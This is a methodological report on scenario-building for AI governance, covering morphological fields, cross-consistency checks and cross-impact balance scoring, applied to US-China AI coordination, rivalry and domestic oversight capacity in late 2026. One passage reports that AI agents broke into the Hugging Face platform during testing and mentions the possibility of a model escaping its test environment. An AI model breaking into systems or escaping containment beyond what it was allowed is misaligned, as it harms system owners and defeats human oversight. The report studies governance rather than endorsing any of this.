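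Overlapping meanings cause a different problem, which Johansen's field illustrates. Its four variables are the type of actor that threatens Norway and the actor's goal, method and means, and his group judged them to be independent. They give 4 × 4 × 8 × 6 = 768 configurations, of which only 12 passed the consistency check. One goal is "military exercise, intelligence gathering", and one method is "peace time operations", which Johansen describes as routine deployments for exercises, intelligence gathering and so on. The two are nearly the same thing, and in the 12 remaining configurations they occur only together. In the full field, 240 configurations (31%) contain one without the other. The check removed all of these, though many would have failed for other reasons as well.

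This did little harm to Johansen's analysis, because he wanted a complete list of threats, which he then grouped into six classes. But the reduction of more than 98% partly reflects the group's vocabulary, so it is a misleading measure of how few kinds of threat are possible.

Ritchey's defence of overlapping variables works well for the bomb shelters, where the two variables came from different documents and the conflict between them was worth knowing about. It is weaker when one team writes all the definitions, as in the running field, because an overlap would then mostly reflect how the team uses words. The variables in the running field must therefore be independent in meaning, but they can influence each other causally to any degree.

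The team can check this by taking each pair of variables and imagining an event that changes one without affecting the evidence for the other. If a government dismisses its inspectors, its record of alerts sent to other countries stays the same. A new export control on chips raises rivalry but does not change the law on inspecting models. A first exchange of test results raises coordination even if every export control remains in force. Each event might later affect the other variable, but that would be a causal influence, which is acceptable.

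### Coding the world of late 2026

Applying the definitions to a real situation is a good way to test them. The evidence below runs to 2 December 2026.

The EU has the most visible new powers over AI developers. Providers of general-purpose AI models have had duties under its AI Act since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026 (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them, and fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

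The requests also show how much the AI Office doesn't know. In July, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic has reported similar incidents. The AI Office sent both companies further questions on 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that the companies do report incidents but that the Commission lacks an overall picture and has learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, which a legal power to demand information cannot solve.

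It is also unclear whether the EU's powers cover unreleased models. Some lawyers argue the AI Act applies only to models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped the test environment and affected the EU market. The Commission might therefore have no authority until after an accident.

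These powers would give the EU at least partial capacity if it were coded as a host. But domestic capacity concerns the governments that host frontier developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies. The EU can keep a model out of its own market, which may greatly affect a company's revenue, but it cannot order a halt to training in California. Coders would also need to decide whether any European developer, such as France's Mistral, belongs at the frontier. To include European influence over American companies, a team could add a variable for the market power of other governments.

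The US government therefore matters most here. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor may learn a lot about unreleased models, but a voluntary accord does not entitle the government to that information or let it order a halt. On this evidence, US capacity is weak. The field uses the lowest level among the hosts, so the overall coding is weak whatever the level in China.

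A coder could reasonably object that American capacity extends beyond the federal accord. Virkkunen told reporters that several US states were already investigating the companies. If a state can compel a developer to hand over information about an unreleased model, the coder could defend a rating of "partial". That rating depends on whether one state's powers count as the capacity of the host government, which the definition does not specify.

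The main development in coordination is the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced on 25 September, after the summit covered in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported.

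The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's account that they agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for communication and coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it mentions no specific military commitment.

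Coded strictly, coordination is "none", because neither government has publicly reported an alert or an exchange of test results. "Limited" is a serious alternative, since a coder might count the discussion in Shenzhen as a first act under the September agreement, and the governments could be using the channel in secret. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, published by Logogram, describes a proposal from the think tank IAPS for a lightweight but formal way to notify the other side of incidents and share information. One confirmed notification of this kind would be enough to code coordination as "limited".

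Rivalry is easier to code. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Bessent said American AI companies needed to keep their technological lead. Rivalry is coded as intense because a great power had tightened a measure against another within the past twelve months.

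Someone who judged rivalry by diplomatic tone would probably choose "managed". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes hand-holding, a brief hug and a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027. The United States still lets Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, under licence. The running field excludes tone because leaders can change it without giving anything up, but a test that reaches its highest level after one new export rule is arguably too sensitive.

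| Variable | Strict coding | Main alternative | What the choice depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic capacity | Weak | Partial | Whether the powers of US states count |
| Coordination | None | Limited | Whether talks count, or only alerts and exchanges |
| Rivalry | Intense | Managed | Whether one new export rule is enough |

The strict coding puts the world at the "weak governance" end of the composite axis. Accepting or rejecting each of the three alternatives gives eight codings, which range from 0 to 3 on the earlier 0–6 scale, so even the most favourable reaches only the middle of the axis.

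Six of the eight codings are mixed. For example, if coders accept only the alternative for coordination, the result is weak capacity, limited coordination and intense rivalry. The events of November suggest this combination, since Washington tightened its chip rules in the same week that the presidents discussed keeping AI under human control. Someone who followed only the composite axis might think little had changed that week.

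Further changes may come soon, as Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU is also interested in a global agreement on AI now that the US midterm elections are over. Under this report's definitions, such an agreement would count as binding coordination only if it limited AI development or use and the great powers that host frontier developers joined it and acted on it.

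## Cross-consistency assessment: removing pairs that cannot coexist

The running field has 27 configurations, some of which may describe worlds that could not exist. Cross-consistency assessment (CCA) removes these by judging whether pairs of levels can coexist, so ruling out one pair can remove many configurations.

### Why analysts judge pairs

A field of *N* variables with *v* levels each has ½*N*(*N* − 1) pairs of variables, and each pair of variables has *v*² pairs of levels. Analysts therefore have to judge ½*N*(*N* − 1)*v*² pairs, a number that grows quadratically with *N*. The number of configurations is *v*ᴺ, which grows exponentially. Ritchey gives the figures for variables with four levels.

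| Variables | Pairs of variables | Pairs of levels | Configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 48 | 64 |
| 4 | 6 | 96 | 256 |
| 6 | 15 | 240 | 4,096 |
| 9 | 36 | 576 | 262,144 |

A group that spends two minutes on each pair could judge the 240 pairs of a six-variable field in eight hours. At the same pace, examining all 4,096 configurations would take about 137 hours. A seventh variable would add 96 pairs but 12,288 configurations.

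The running field is too small to benefit from this saving. Its three variables give 3 × 9 = 27 pairs of levels and also 27 configurations, so a team could read every configuration instead. CCA still helps because a pair is easier to think about than a whole world, and the reason for rejecting a pair applies to every configuration that contains it. The saving starts as soon as the team adds a fourth variable with three levels, which gives 81 configurations but only 54 pairs.

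### From connections to verdicts

The group first asks which variables constrain each other directly. In Ritchey's terms, two variables are connected if at least one level of the first is incompatible with a level of the second. If the group finds no incompatible levels, it leaves that part of the matrix blank. The group could identify all the connections in advance, but Ritchey usually asks about each pair of variables as the group reaches it, because people are often unsure until they have compared a few levels.

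For connected variables, the group checks whether each pair of levels can coexist. Ritchey's main example is a project on how well Swedish rescue services were prepared for accidents with hazardous materials. The group judged that a service with a full preparedness plan could not have staff with only basic training.

Wording these questions takes care because people from different professions often mean different things by the same term. Ritchey wants an outside facilitator who has no stake in the answer. He calls CCA a "garbage detector" because the first attempt usually shows that some levels are too vague to judge, and the group then redefines them.

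Ritchey marks a pair of levels with a hyphen if they fit together well, K if the pair is possible but marginal, and X if it is impossible. Zwicky, who worked by hand, used only "possible" and "impossible". Software can handle many more grades, but Ritchey warns against using finer grades than the group's knowledge supports.

Some analysts use more grades. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), which builds scenarios for the future of human technology, rates each pair from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency) and eliminates eight of 20 pairs. The researchers asked Claude, a large language model, for arguments about each pair but made the judgements themselves. The extra grades can also help rank the surviving configurations. Levin (2012), in *Morphological methods for design of modular systems (a survey)*, describes an engineering version of the method that rates a combination's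 fit by its least compatible pair.

Besides a verdict, each constraint gets a label for its type.

| Type | Why the levels exclude each other | Example from Ritchey |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | Their meanings contradict each other | Shelters "only" in the largest cities, and the same shelter quality for everyone |
| Empirical | Experience or science makes the pair impossible or highly improbable | Earthquakes, and a strategy of preventing the hazard |
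| Normative | The pair would be bad practice or unethical | Specialised equipment for rescue services that lack the training to use it |

The fire chiefs in the hazardous materials project knew that a rescue service could own equipment its staff could not use, and similar problems had occurred before. They still excluded that pair because they were designing a good service.

Critics can tell from the labels what kind of objection to look for. They can challenge a formal constraint by examining the definitions, and an empirical one by finding a counterexample. Anyone with different values can challenge a normative constraint, and Ritchey wants analysts to use such constraints with care and mark them clearly.

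Normative constraints do not belong in a scenario set for testing policies, because the world may turn out in ways that nobody should accept. For example, if an analyst is alarmed by a configuration in which great powers have full control over their AI developers and no commitments to one another, that is a good reason to keep the configuration and prepare for it.

The group should write down its reason for each verdict immediately, since people soon forget or confuse those reasons. Ritchey expects clients to question the open pairs as well as the impossible ones, and to ask for an example of a pair the group considers possible. Once the matrix is complete, software deletes every configuration that contains a pair marked X.

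### Working through the 27 configurations

In the running example, some levels of domestic capacity cannot coexist with some levels of coordination, and the same is true of coordination and rivalry. Every level of capacity can coexist with every level of rivalry, because intense rivalry could lead a government either to free its developers or to control them tightly. Rivalry may still push capacity up or down, and cross-impact balance analysis is the method for examining that influence.

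This leaves 18 pairs to judge. A strict set of verdicts might look like this.

| | No coordination | Limited coordination | Binding coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak capacity | Good fit | Good fit | **Impossible** |
| Partial capacity | Good fit | Good fit | Marginal |
| Strong capacity | Good fit | Good fit | Good fit |
| Low rivalry | Good fit | Good fit | Good fit |
| Managed rivalry | Good fit | Good fit | Good fit |
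| Intense rivalry | Good fit | Good fit | **Impossible** |

Both exclusions are empirical. The recorded reason for the first could be that a government cannot carry out a treaty limiting developers it can neither see nor stop. The reason for the second could be that great powers won't accept limits on their own AI while adding measures to hold back one another's.

Excluding weak capacity with binding coordination deletes three configurations, one for each level of rivalry. Excluding binding coordination with intense rivalry also deletes three, one for each level of capacity. One configuration contains both pairs, so the two exclusions delete 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 configurations, all with binding coordination.

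| With binding coordination | Low rivalry | Managed rivalry | Intense rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak capacity | Deleted | Deleted | Deleted |
| Partial capacity | Kept | Kept | Deleted |
| Strong capacity | Kept | Kept | Deleted |

The other 18 configurations, with limited or no coordination, all survive, which brings the total to 22 of 27, or 81%. Ritchey calls this share the solution space quotient. It does not measure how probable the combinations are, so the five deleted configurations were not necessarily 19% of the likely futures.

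A set of verdicts that rules out the present must be wrong. These verdicts keep all eight defensible codings of late 2026, because none of those codings includes binding coordination.

A composite axis with three steps covers only three of the 22 configurations:

- weak capacity, no coordination and intense rivalry
- partial capacity, limited coordination and managed rivalry
- strong capacity, binding coordination and low rivalry

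The other 19 are off-axis configurations, in which the three variables do not line up. Some are close to a step on the axis, but seven combine the best-governed level of one variable with the worst-governed level of another. In one of the seven, each great power supervises its developers closely, makes no commitments to the others and keeps tightening its export controls.

### Could a government with weak capacity keep a binding treaty?

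Weak capacity and binding coordination are formally compatible, because the running definitions deliberately define them independently. But the empirical case against the pair is fairly strong, since a government cannot keep promises about companies it can neither observe nor stop. A government that wanted to sign a treaty would probably first pass a law giving itself the necessary powers, and its capacity would then no longer be weak.

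However, the running field counts any treaty that limits the development or use of AI as binding. Two great powers could agree to keep humans in command of their own weapons, as Trump and Xi reportedly discussed in Shenzhen, without having any power over private companies. That would be binding coordination with weak capacity. A team that accepts this counterexample can downgrade the pair to marginal, or it can reserve "binding" for treaties that limit what frontier developers do and count a purely military treaty as limited coordination. The figure of 22 is based on this narrower definition.

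Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, suggest that third parties such as the International Atomic Energy Agency could do the monitoring, provided every side trusts them to detect violations and keep secrets. AI developers might admit such inspectors voluntarily. But a company could withdraw its consent as soon as it had something to hide, and the host government could not order it to stop training. Under the narrower definition, "impossible" is a reasonable verdict, though someone who expects unusually cooperative companies could defend "marginal".

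### Could intense rivals keep one?

The pair of binding coordination and intense rivalry is harder to exclude. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) provides the best argument for excluding it. An arms control treaty needs enough monitoring to show each side that the other complies, but monitoring can also reveal so much that it threatens a country's security. Coe and Vaynman consider this the main reason arms control has been so rare. AI might make the problem worse, since an inspector who checks a data centre for forbidden training runs could also learn how a company builds its best models.

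Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the status quo that the United States wants to preserve. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* adds that rivals must be open to a deal in principle before the details of enforcement matter. That openness seemed to be missing when the piece was published.

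Existing treaties can also break down as relations worsen. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, a nuclear arms treaty with the United States, a year after it invaded Ukraine. Three other treaties that had stabilised competition between East and West had already collapsed.

Cold War history is evidence on the other side. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. President Reagan had called the Soviet Union the "evil empire" and was pursuing missile defences. Egel and Vaynman point out that the Soviet Union was also violating the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with a radar at Krasnoyarsk. The two governments negotiated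 anyway, and the Soviet Union did not address its violations until 1989.

A treaty also doesn't require governments to stop seeking an advantage. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that supporters of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty advanced disarmament, stability and advantage at the same time. A government that treats AI as a contest might sign a treaty because it expects the limits to hurt its rival more.

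Rarity is also a weak reason for exclusion. Defence ministries would not drop war between states from their scenarios for being rare, and arms control agreements are somewhat more frequent. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 agreements since 1713.

Vaynman's explanation of when rivals sign treaties supports a verdict between the two extremes. A government that is sure its adversary would cheat signs nothing. Political upheaval in the adversary's country can make the government less sure, so that an agreement with heavy monitoring becomes worth the risk. Intense rivalry therefore makes a treaty unlikely, but the outcome also depends on what each government believes about the other, which the running field does not include.

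Trachtenberg's argument is also about "meaningful" arms control, whereas the running field's test is only whether governments have acted on a treaty that limits AI. The field counts rivalry as intense if there has been even one new export control within the past twelve months. If two great powers had an AI treaty in force and one of them tightened its chip rules, the world would immediately have both binding coordination and intense rivalry. The treaty might suffer later, but it would still exist. "Marginal" is therefore the better rating for this pair under these definitions, and "impossible" would require a much more demanding definition of intense rivalry.

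| Verdicts | Surviving configurations | Quotient |
|---|---|---|
| Weak–binding and binding–intense both impossible | 22 | 81% |
| Weak–binding impossible, binding–intense marginal | 24 | 89% |
| Both marginal | 27 | 100% |

Allowing binding coordination to coexist with intense rivalry restores two configurations, those with partial or strong capacity. The other exclusion still removes the third, which has weak capacity. The composite axis still covers only three configurations in every row of the table, so the argument for keeping the variables separate hardly depends on who is right about treaties between rivals.

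### Why so many configurations survive

Ritchey puts the quotient between 1% and 10% for most morphological fields. The quotient for the running example is 81%, so its consistency test seems to have been unusually lenient.

Much of the difference comes from the field's size. A configuration contains one pair of levels for each pair of variables, so configurations in a larger field have more chances to include an impossible pair. In the strict matrix, two of the 27 pairs are impossible, or about 7%. If every pair of levels in a larger field independently had the same chance of being impossible, the expected quotient would be 25/27 raised to the number of pairs of variables. This gives 79% for three variables, 32% for six and 6% for nine. A nine-variable field would fall within Ritchey's usual range even if its analysts were no stricter.

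Analysts can also reach a low quotient by excluding many pairs. In Johansen's four-variable field of threats to Norway, only 1.6% of configurations remained because his group ruled out 119 of the 176 pairs. Some types of actor, goal, method and means clearly don't belong together, such as a lone individual and the large-scale use of military force. Levels of political variables like rivalry and coordination rarely exclude each other so clearly.

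The time horizon also affects how many configurations CCA can remove. Ritchey calls a field "hyper-coherent" if nearly all its configurations survive, and he says this often happens with scenarios about the long-term future, because analysts can confidently exclude so little. A team writing scenarios for January 2027 could drop binding coordination altogether, since governments could hardly negotiate a treaty and bring it into force within a few weeks, but a team writing about 2036 could not. Ritchey sees nothing necessarily wrong with a high quotient, which may reflect the nature of the problem. But CCA then does little to shorten the list, and the team needs another way to choose its scenarios.

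### The diagonal pattern

Both impossible pairs in the strict matrix are in a corner of their part of the table. Ritchey finds this typical of variables whose levels run from low to high. The exclusions tend to fall in two opposite corners, leaving an open diagonal that he calls the "main sequence". In the hazardous materials project, the group ruled out extensive training with poor equipment, and specialised equipment with poor training. Services along the diagonal had roughly matching levels of training and equipment.

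A composite axis follows such a diagonal, so it works best when both corners are closed. In the running field, only one corner is closed for each connected pair of variables. Strong capacity is possible without a treaty. Low rivalry does not require an agreement either, and Vaynman notes that states with aligned interests can show restraint informally.

Suppose a team nevertheless closed both corners for all three pairs of variables, so that no configuration could combine the best-governed level of one variable with the worst-governed level of another. Of the 27 configurations, 15 would remain. Three would be on the composite axis, and each of the other 12 would differ from a step on the axis by one level of one variable, so merging would be a reasonable approximation. But to justify merging, the team would have to declare four more pairs of levels impossible, including strong capacity with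 no coordination, and it would be hard to find good reasons for all of them.

### Counting an indirect link twice

According to Ritchey, beginners often exclude too much because they look for incompatible levels in every pair of variables. A common mistake is to treat an indirect link as direct. If two variables each constrain a third, they may already constrain each other through it. Adding a direct constraint between them can then delete possible configurations.

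For example, an analyst might conclude that strong capacity cannot coexist with intense rivalry because intense rivals sign no treaties and governments without treaty obligations have little reason to supervise developers. This argument depends on a third factor, coordination, and its second step is only a tendency. A government might supervise developers closely to protect its own citizens, even without a treaty. Excluding this pair in addition to the two strict exclusions would leave 20 configurations instead of 22, removing the two that combine strong capacity and intense rivalry with limited or no coordination.

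The team can test whether a link is direct by holding the third variable fixed. For example, it could imagine a world without any coordination and ask whether intense rivalry still rules out strong capacity. It does not, so the team should keep the pair.

Indirect exclusions can remove an option from every scenario even when nobody rules it out directly. Johansen's group judged that no state, including Russia, could take military control of all of Norway in the foreseeable future. The group also assumed that an enemy would need such control to overthrow the Norwegian government. Together, these judgements removed every scenario in which the goal was regime change, although the group had considered it a possible goal for a state. The field therefore lost its most extreme threat largely because of one estimate of Russian military strength.

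An additional direct exclusion between states and regime change would not have changed the result, because those configurations had already been removed. But if Russia's forces later grew and the group revised its estimate, the extra exclusion could have kept regime change out of the scenarios until someone remembered why it had been added. Johansen recommends a sensitivity analysis, in which analysts change individual verdicts to see how the outcome changes. This works better if each reason appears in the matrix only once.

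### Contradictions among three levels

Some combinations are impossible even though each pair within them is possible. A family might be able to afford any two of a car, a holiday and a new kitchen, but not all three. Levin gives the formal rule for the basic method, which accepts a combination if every two of its elements are compatible, so it would wrongly accept all three purchases together.

The running field may contain such a contradiction in the configuration of partial capacity, binding coordination and managed rivalry, which survives the strict verdicts. Suppose for simplicity that partial capacity always means that a government can order a developer to stop training but cannot demand information from it.

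- Partial capacity can go with binding coordination. Vaynman argues that states on good terms may sign formal agreements with only light monitoring, such as self-reporting. A government could pass on whatever its developers volunteered.
- Binding coordination can go with managed rivalry. Rivals who suspect each other of cheating want heavy monitoring, which a government with strong capacity could provide.
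- Partial capacity can go with managed rivalry, because restricting chip exports to a rival requires no access to one's own developers' models.

But if all three occur together, the rivals insist on monitoring that the host government lacks the power to provide. Neither side can verify the treaty, so they probably never act on it. Deleting this configuration would leave 21 configurations.

The contradiction is empirical and might be resolvable. Egel and Vaynman describe how, from the 1970s onwards, satellites allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to monitor some agreements without inspections. If a rival could measure from outside how much computing power a data centre used for training, the host government's lack of information would matter less.

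Passing every pairwise check is therefore necessary for a coherent scenario, but not sufficient. Checking every set of three levels from different variables would catch some of the remaining inconsistencies, but it would take more work. Six variables with four levels each have 20 × 64 = 1,280 such sets, more than five times the number of pairs.

It takes less work to change the levels so that the contradiction shows up in pairs. The team could split binding coordination into "binding with self-reporting" and "binding with inspections". Self-reporting would be incompatible with managed rivalry, and inspections with partial capacity. The field would grow to 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 configurations, of which 22 would survive if the team also kept its strict exclusions for both kinds of treaty. The quotient would fall from 81% to 61%, mostly because of the finer division. But the team has to notice a three-way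 contradiction before it can redefine the levels, so someone still needs to read each surviving configuration as a whole.

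## Cross-impact balance analysis: scoring how the variables push each other

A combination of levels can be possible but unlikely to last. A government with strong powers over its AI developers might keep those powers through years of intense rivalry, or the rivalry might lead it to give them up. CCA keeps this combination either way, because strong powers and intense rivalry can coexist. Cross-impact balance analysis (CIB) tests whether each level has enough support from the others to stay as it is.

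Analysts can use the same variables and levels for both CCA and CIB. Kemp-Benedict, Carlsen and Kartha (2019), in *Large-scale scenarios as ‘boundary conditions’*, note that the variables of a CIB study form a morphological field. CIB takes more work, however, because it needs two scores for each pair of levels, while CCA needs one verdict. Analysts score each direction separately because rivalry, for example, may affect capacity differently from how capacity affects rivalry. The 27 pairs in the running example therefore require 54 scores.

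### From scores to consistent scenarios

*Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) explains the calculation. Experts usually score each influence from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes), with 0 for no influence. They can use scores outside this range for exceptionally strong influences. They score only direct influences, because combining the scores accounts for indirect ones.

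Let *C*ᵢⱼ(*k*, *l*) be the score for the influence of level *k* of variable *i* on level *l* of variable *j*. In a configuration *z*, variable *i* has the level *z*ᵢ. The impact score of a level is the sum of all the influences on it:

θⱼ(*l*) = Σᵢ *C*ᵢⱼ(*z*ᵢ, *l*)

A configuration is consistent if every variable is at its best-supported level or at one tied for best, that is, if θⱼ(*z*ⱼ) ≥ θⱼ(*l*) for every variable *j* and level *l*.

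The consistency value of a variable is the impact score of its present level minus the highest impact score among its other levels. The consistency value of a configuration is the lowest of these, so one variable with a negative value makes the whole configuration inconsistent. A positive value means every variable's present level scores higher than its alternatives, zero means at least one is tied with an alternative, and a negative value means at least one scores lower than an alternative.

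Weimer-Jehle demonstrates the method with five acquaintances who influence one another's opinions on a public question. Each can agree, disagree or be indifferent, which gives 3⁵ = 243 configurations. Only two are consistent. In one, everybody is indifferent, and in the other, Nancy and Max agree while Tom, Ray and Helen disagree. Tom and Ray hold the same opinion in both, although neither influences the other directly. A scenario writer who saw only these two configurations might conclude that Tom and Ray listen to each other, or that their opinions are one variable.

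### A worked example with invented scores

To keep the sums short, suppose each governance variable has only two levels. The scores below are invented to show how the method works. Each score favours one level and counts equally against the other, so every pair adds up to zero. Weimer-Jehle recommends this zero-sum scoring, although the calculation doesn't require it.

| Influence of | on strong capacity | on weak capacity | on binding coordination | on no coordination | on low rivalry | on intense rivalry |
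|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong capacity | | | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak capacity | | | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Binding coordination | +2 | −2 | | | +1 | −1 |
| No coordination | 0 | 0 | | | −1 | +1 |
| Low rivalry | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | | |
| Intense rivalry | −1 | +1 | −2 | +2 | | |

Each score has a plausible rationale. A binding treaty favours strong capacity by 2 because it makes governments build up the powers they need to carry it out. The absence of a treaty has no effect on capacity, since a government can supervise developers for its own reasons. Intense rivalry favours weak capacity by 1, assuming that a government in a race hesitates to slow its own companies down.

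In the configuration of strong capacity, no coordination and intense rivalry, strong capacity receives 0 from the lack of coordination and −1 from intense rivalry, a total of −1. Weak capacity therefore totals +1, and capacity is under pressure to change. The other two variables are stable, because the lack of coordination receives −1 from strong capacity and +2 from intense rivalry, a total of +1, and intense rivalry receives +1 from the lack of coordination.

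The next table gives these sums for all eight configurations. The opposite level of a variable has the same score with the sign reversed, so a variable is stable if the score of its current level is zero or higher, and its consistency value is twice that score.

| Capacity | Coordination | Rivalry | Score of capacity level | Score of coordination level | Score of rivalry level | Consistency value |
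|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Binding | Low | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 | **2** |
| Strong | Binding | Intense | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | −2 |
| Strong | None | Low | 0 + 0 = 0 | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 − 1 = −1 | −4 |
| Strong | None | Intense | 0 − 1 = −1 | −1 + 2 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | −2 |
| Weak | Binding | Low | −2 + 0 = −2 | −2 + 1 = −1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | −4 |
| Weak | Binding | Intense | −2 + 1 = −1 | −2 − 2 = −4 | 0 − 1 = −1 | −8 |
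| Weak | None | Low | 0 + 0 = 0 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | −2 |
| Weak | None | Intense | 0 + 1 = 1 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 0 + 1 = 1 | **2** |

Only two configurations are consistent, and they are the two ends of the composite axis. With these scores, a writer could therefore merge the three variables into that axis without losing any consistent configuration.

The example also shows how CIB can represent an outcome that depends on two conditions together. Binding coordination gains 1 point for strong capacity and 1 for low rivalry, but loses 2 points for the opposite of either, so its total is positive only if both conditions hold. Weimer-Jehle uses the same pattern of scores to construct a logical "and". He proves that CIB can represent any system with a finite number of states, although a complicated system may need auxiliary variables.

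Cross-impact balance analysis would help with the three-way contradiction in the previous section, where partial capacity, binding coordination and managed rivalry are compatible in pairs but not all together. Suppose that partial capacity and managed rivalry each score −1 for their effect on binding coordination, while strong capacity and low rivalry each score +2. The total is +1 for partial capacity with low rivalry and for strong capacity with managed rivalry, but −2 for partial capacity with managed rivalry.

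### Following an unstable world

In a procedure called succession, analysts trace how an inconsistent configuration changes. They move the variables under pressure to their best-supported levels, then recalculate the sums, since each change may put other variables under pressure. They repeat this until they reach a consistent scenario or a repeating cycle of configurations. The process must reach one or the other because a field has a finite number of configurations.

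From strong capacity, no coordination and intense rivalry, a single step is enough. Capacity becomes weak, and the configuration is then consistent.

The outcome can depend on which variables the analysts change first. For example, in a scenario with strong capacity, no coordination and low rivalry, both coordination and rivalry are under pressure to change, and three of Weimer-Jehle's rules for changing variables lead to three different endings.

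| Rule | What happens |
|---|---|
| Change every inconsistent variable at once | Coordination becomes binding while rivalry becomes intense. Both then change back, and the cycle repeats. |
| Change only the most inconsistent variable | Governments sign a treaty, which keeps rivalry low. The result is the well-governed end of the axis. |
| Change the fastest inconsistent variable, assuming that rivalry is fastest and coordination slowest | Rivalry becomes intense, then capacity becomes weak. The result is the badly governed end of the axis. |

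A fourth rule moves variables only to neighbouring levels, which makes no difference when each variable has only two. All four rules lead to the same consistent scenarios, so the choice of rule affects the paths but not the final list.

Ross, Gershenzon and Kleefeld (2026), in *Beyond Consistent Scenarios*, object that changing all variables at once makes them react at the same speed. This is a problem in the cycle above, which requires governments to conclude a treaty just as their rivalry intensifies and abandon it just as the rivalry subsides. If the variables reacted at even slightly different speeds, the cycle would probably disappear.

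The number of starting points that lead to each ending depends just as much on the rule for changing the variables. If all variables change at once, four of the eight configurations end in the cycle, three reach the badly governed end, and only the well-governed end itself leads to the well-governed end. Under either of the other two rules in the table, four configurations lead to each end. These counts are therefore a poor guide to how likely each world is.

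### Does rivalry weaken or strengthen capacity?

The most doubtful score is the one for intense rivalry and weak capacity, since rivalry may instead lead a government to take more control of its developers. Suppose, then, that intense rivalry favours strong capacity by 1 instead of weak capacity by 1, and leave all the other scores unchanged. The four configurations with low rivalry keep the same sums, and the other four become:

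| Capacity | Coordination | Rivalry | Score of capacity level | Score of coordination level | Score of rivalry level | Consistency value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Binding | Intense | 2 + 1 = 3 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Strong | None | Intense | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 | **2** |
| Weak | Binding | Intense | −2 − 1 = −3 | −4 | −1 | −8 |
| Weak | None | Intense | 0 − 1 = −1 | 4 | 1 | −2 |

The two consistent scenarios now both have strong capacity. The first combines it with binding coordination and low rivalry, and the second with no coordination and intense rivalry. Coordination and rivalry still change together, but capacity no longer varies with them, so the composite axis cannot represent the second scenario.

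If the disputed score is zero, strong and weak capacity tie in a world of intense rivalry without agreements. Both versions of that world are then consistent, although only with a consistency value of zero, and the list has three scenarios. This is a sensible result for a team that doesn't know the score's sign.

There is little evidence on the sign. The shift in US policy from safety towards growth fits the view that rivalry weakens capacity. The strict coding of late 2026 also combines intense rivalry with weak capacity. But this is a single observation, and a government that dislikes regulation might have weak capacity even without a foreign rival.

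Nuclear history offers some support for the opposite sign. In 1946, as relations with the Soviet Union deteriorated, the US Congress gave a new commission control over the production of nuclear materials. However, the government had built the wartime nuclear programme itself, whereas private companies develop frontier AI, and taking control of them would be politically harder.

The American chip restrictions of November 2026 are a more recent but ambiguous case. Rivalry with China led Washington to tighten its control over companies that supply computing power. The new rule does not let officials inspect an unreleased model or stop its training, so it does not raise domestic capacity as the running field defines it. Better evidence would come from tracking whether the few host governments gained or lost powers over developers after rivalry intensified.

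The sign of an influence may also depend on circumstances. Weimer-Jehle's 2023 book includes a procedure for context-dependent influences, with a separate matrix for each context. A team could add a variable for whether a government sees its developers mainly as commercial champions or as strategic assets, then use the first set of scores for champions and the second for assets. Together, the two matrices give three different worlds: the well-governed one, and two with intense rivalry and no agreements, one with weak capacity and one with strong capacity.

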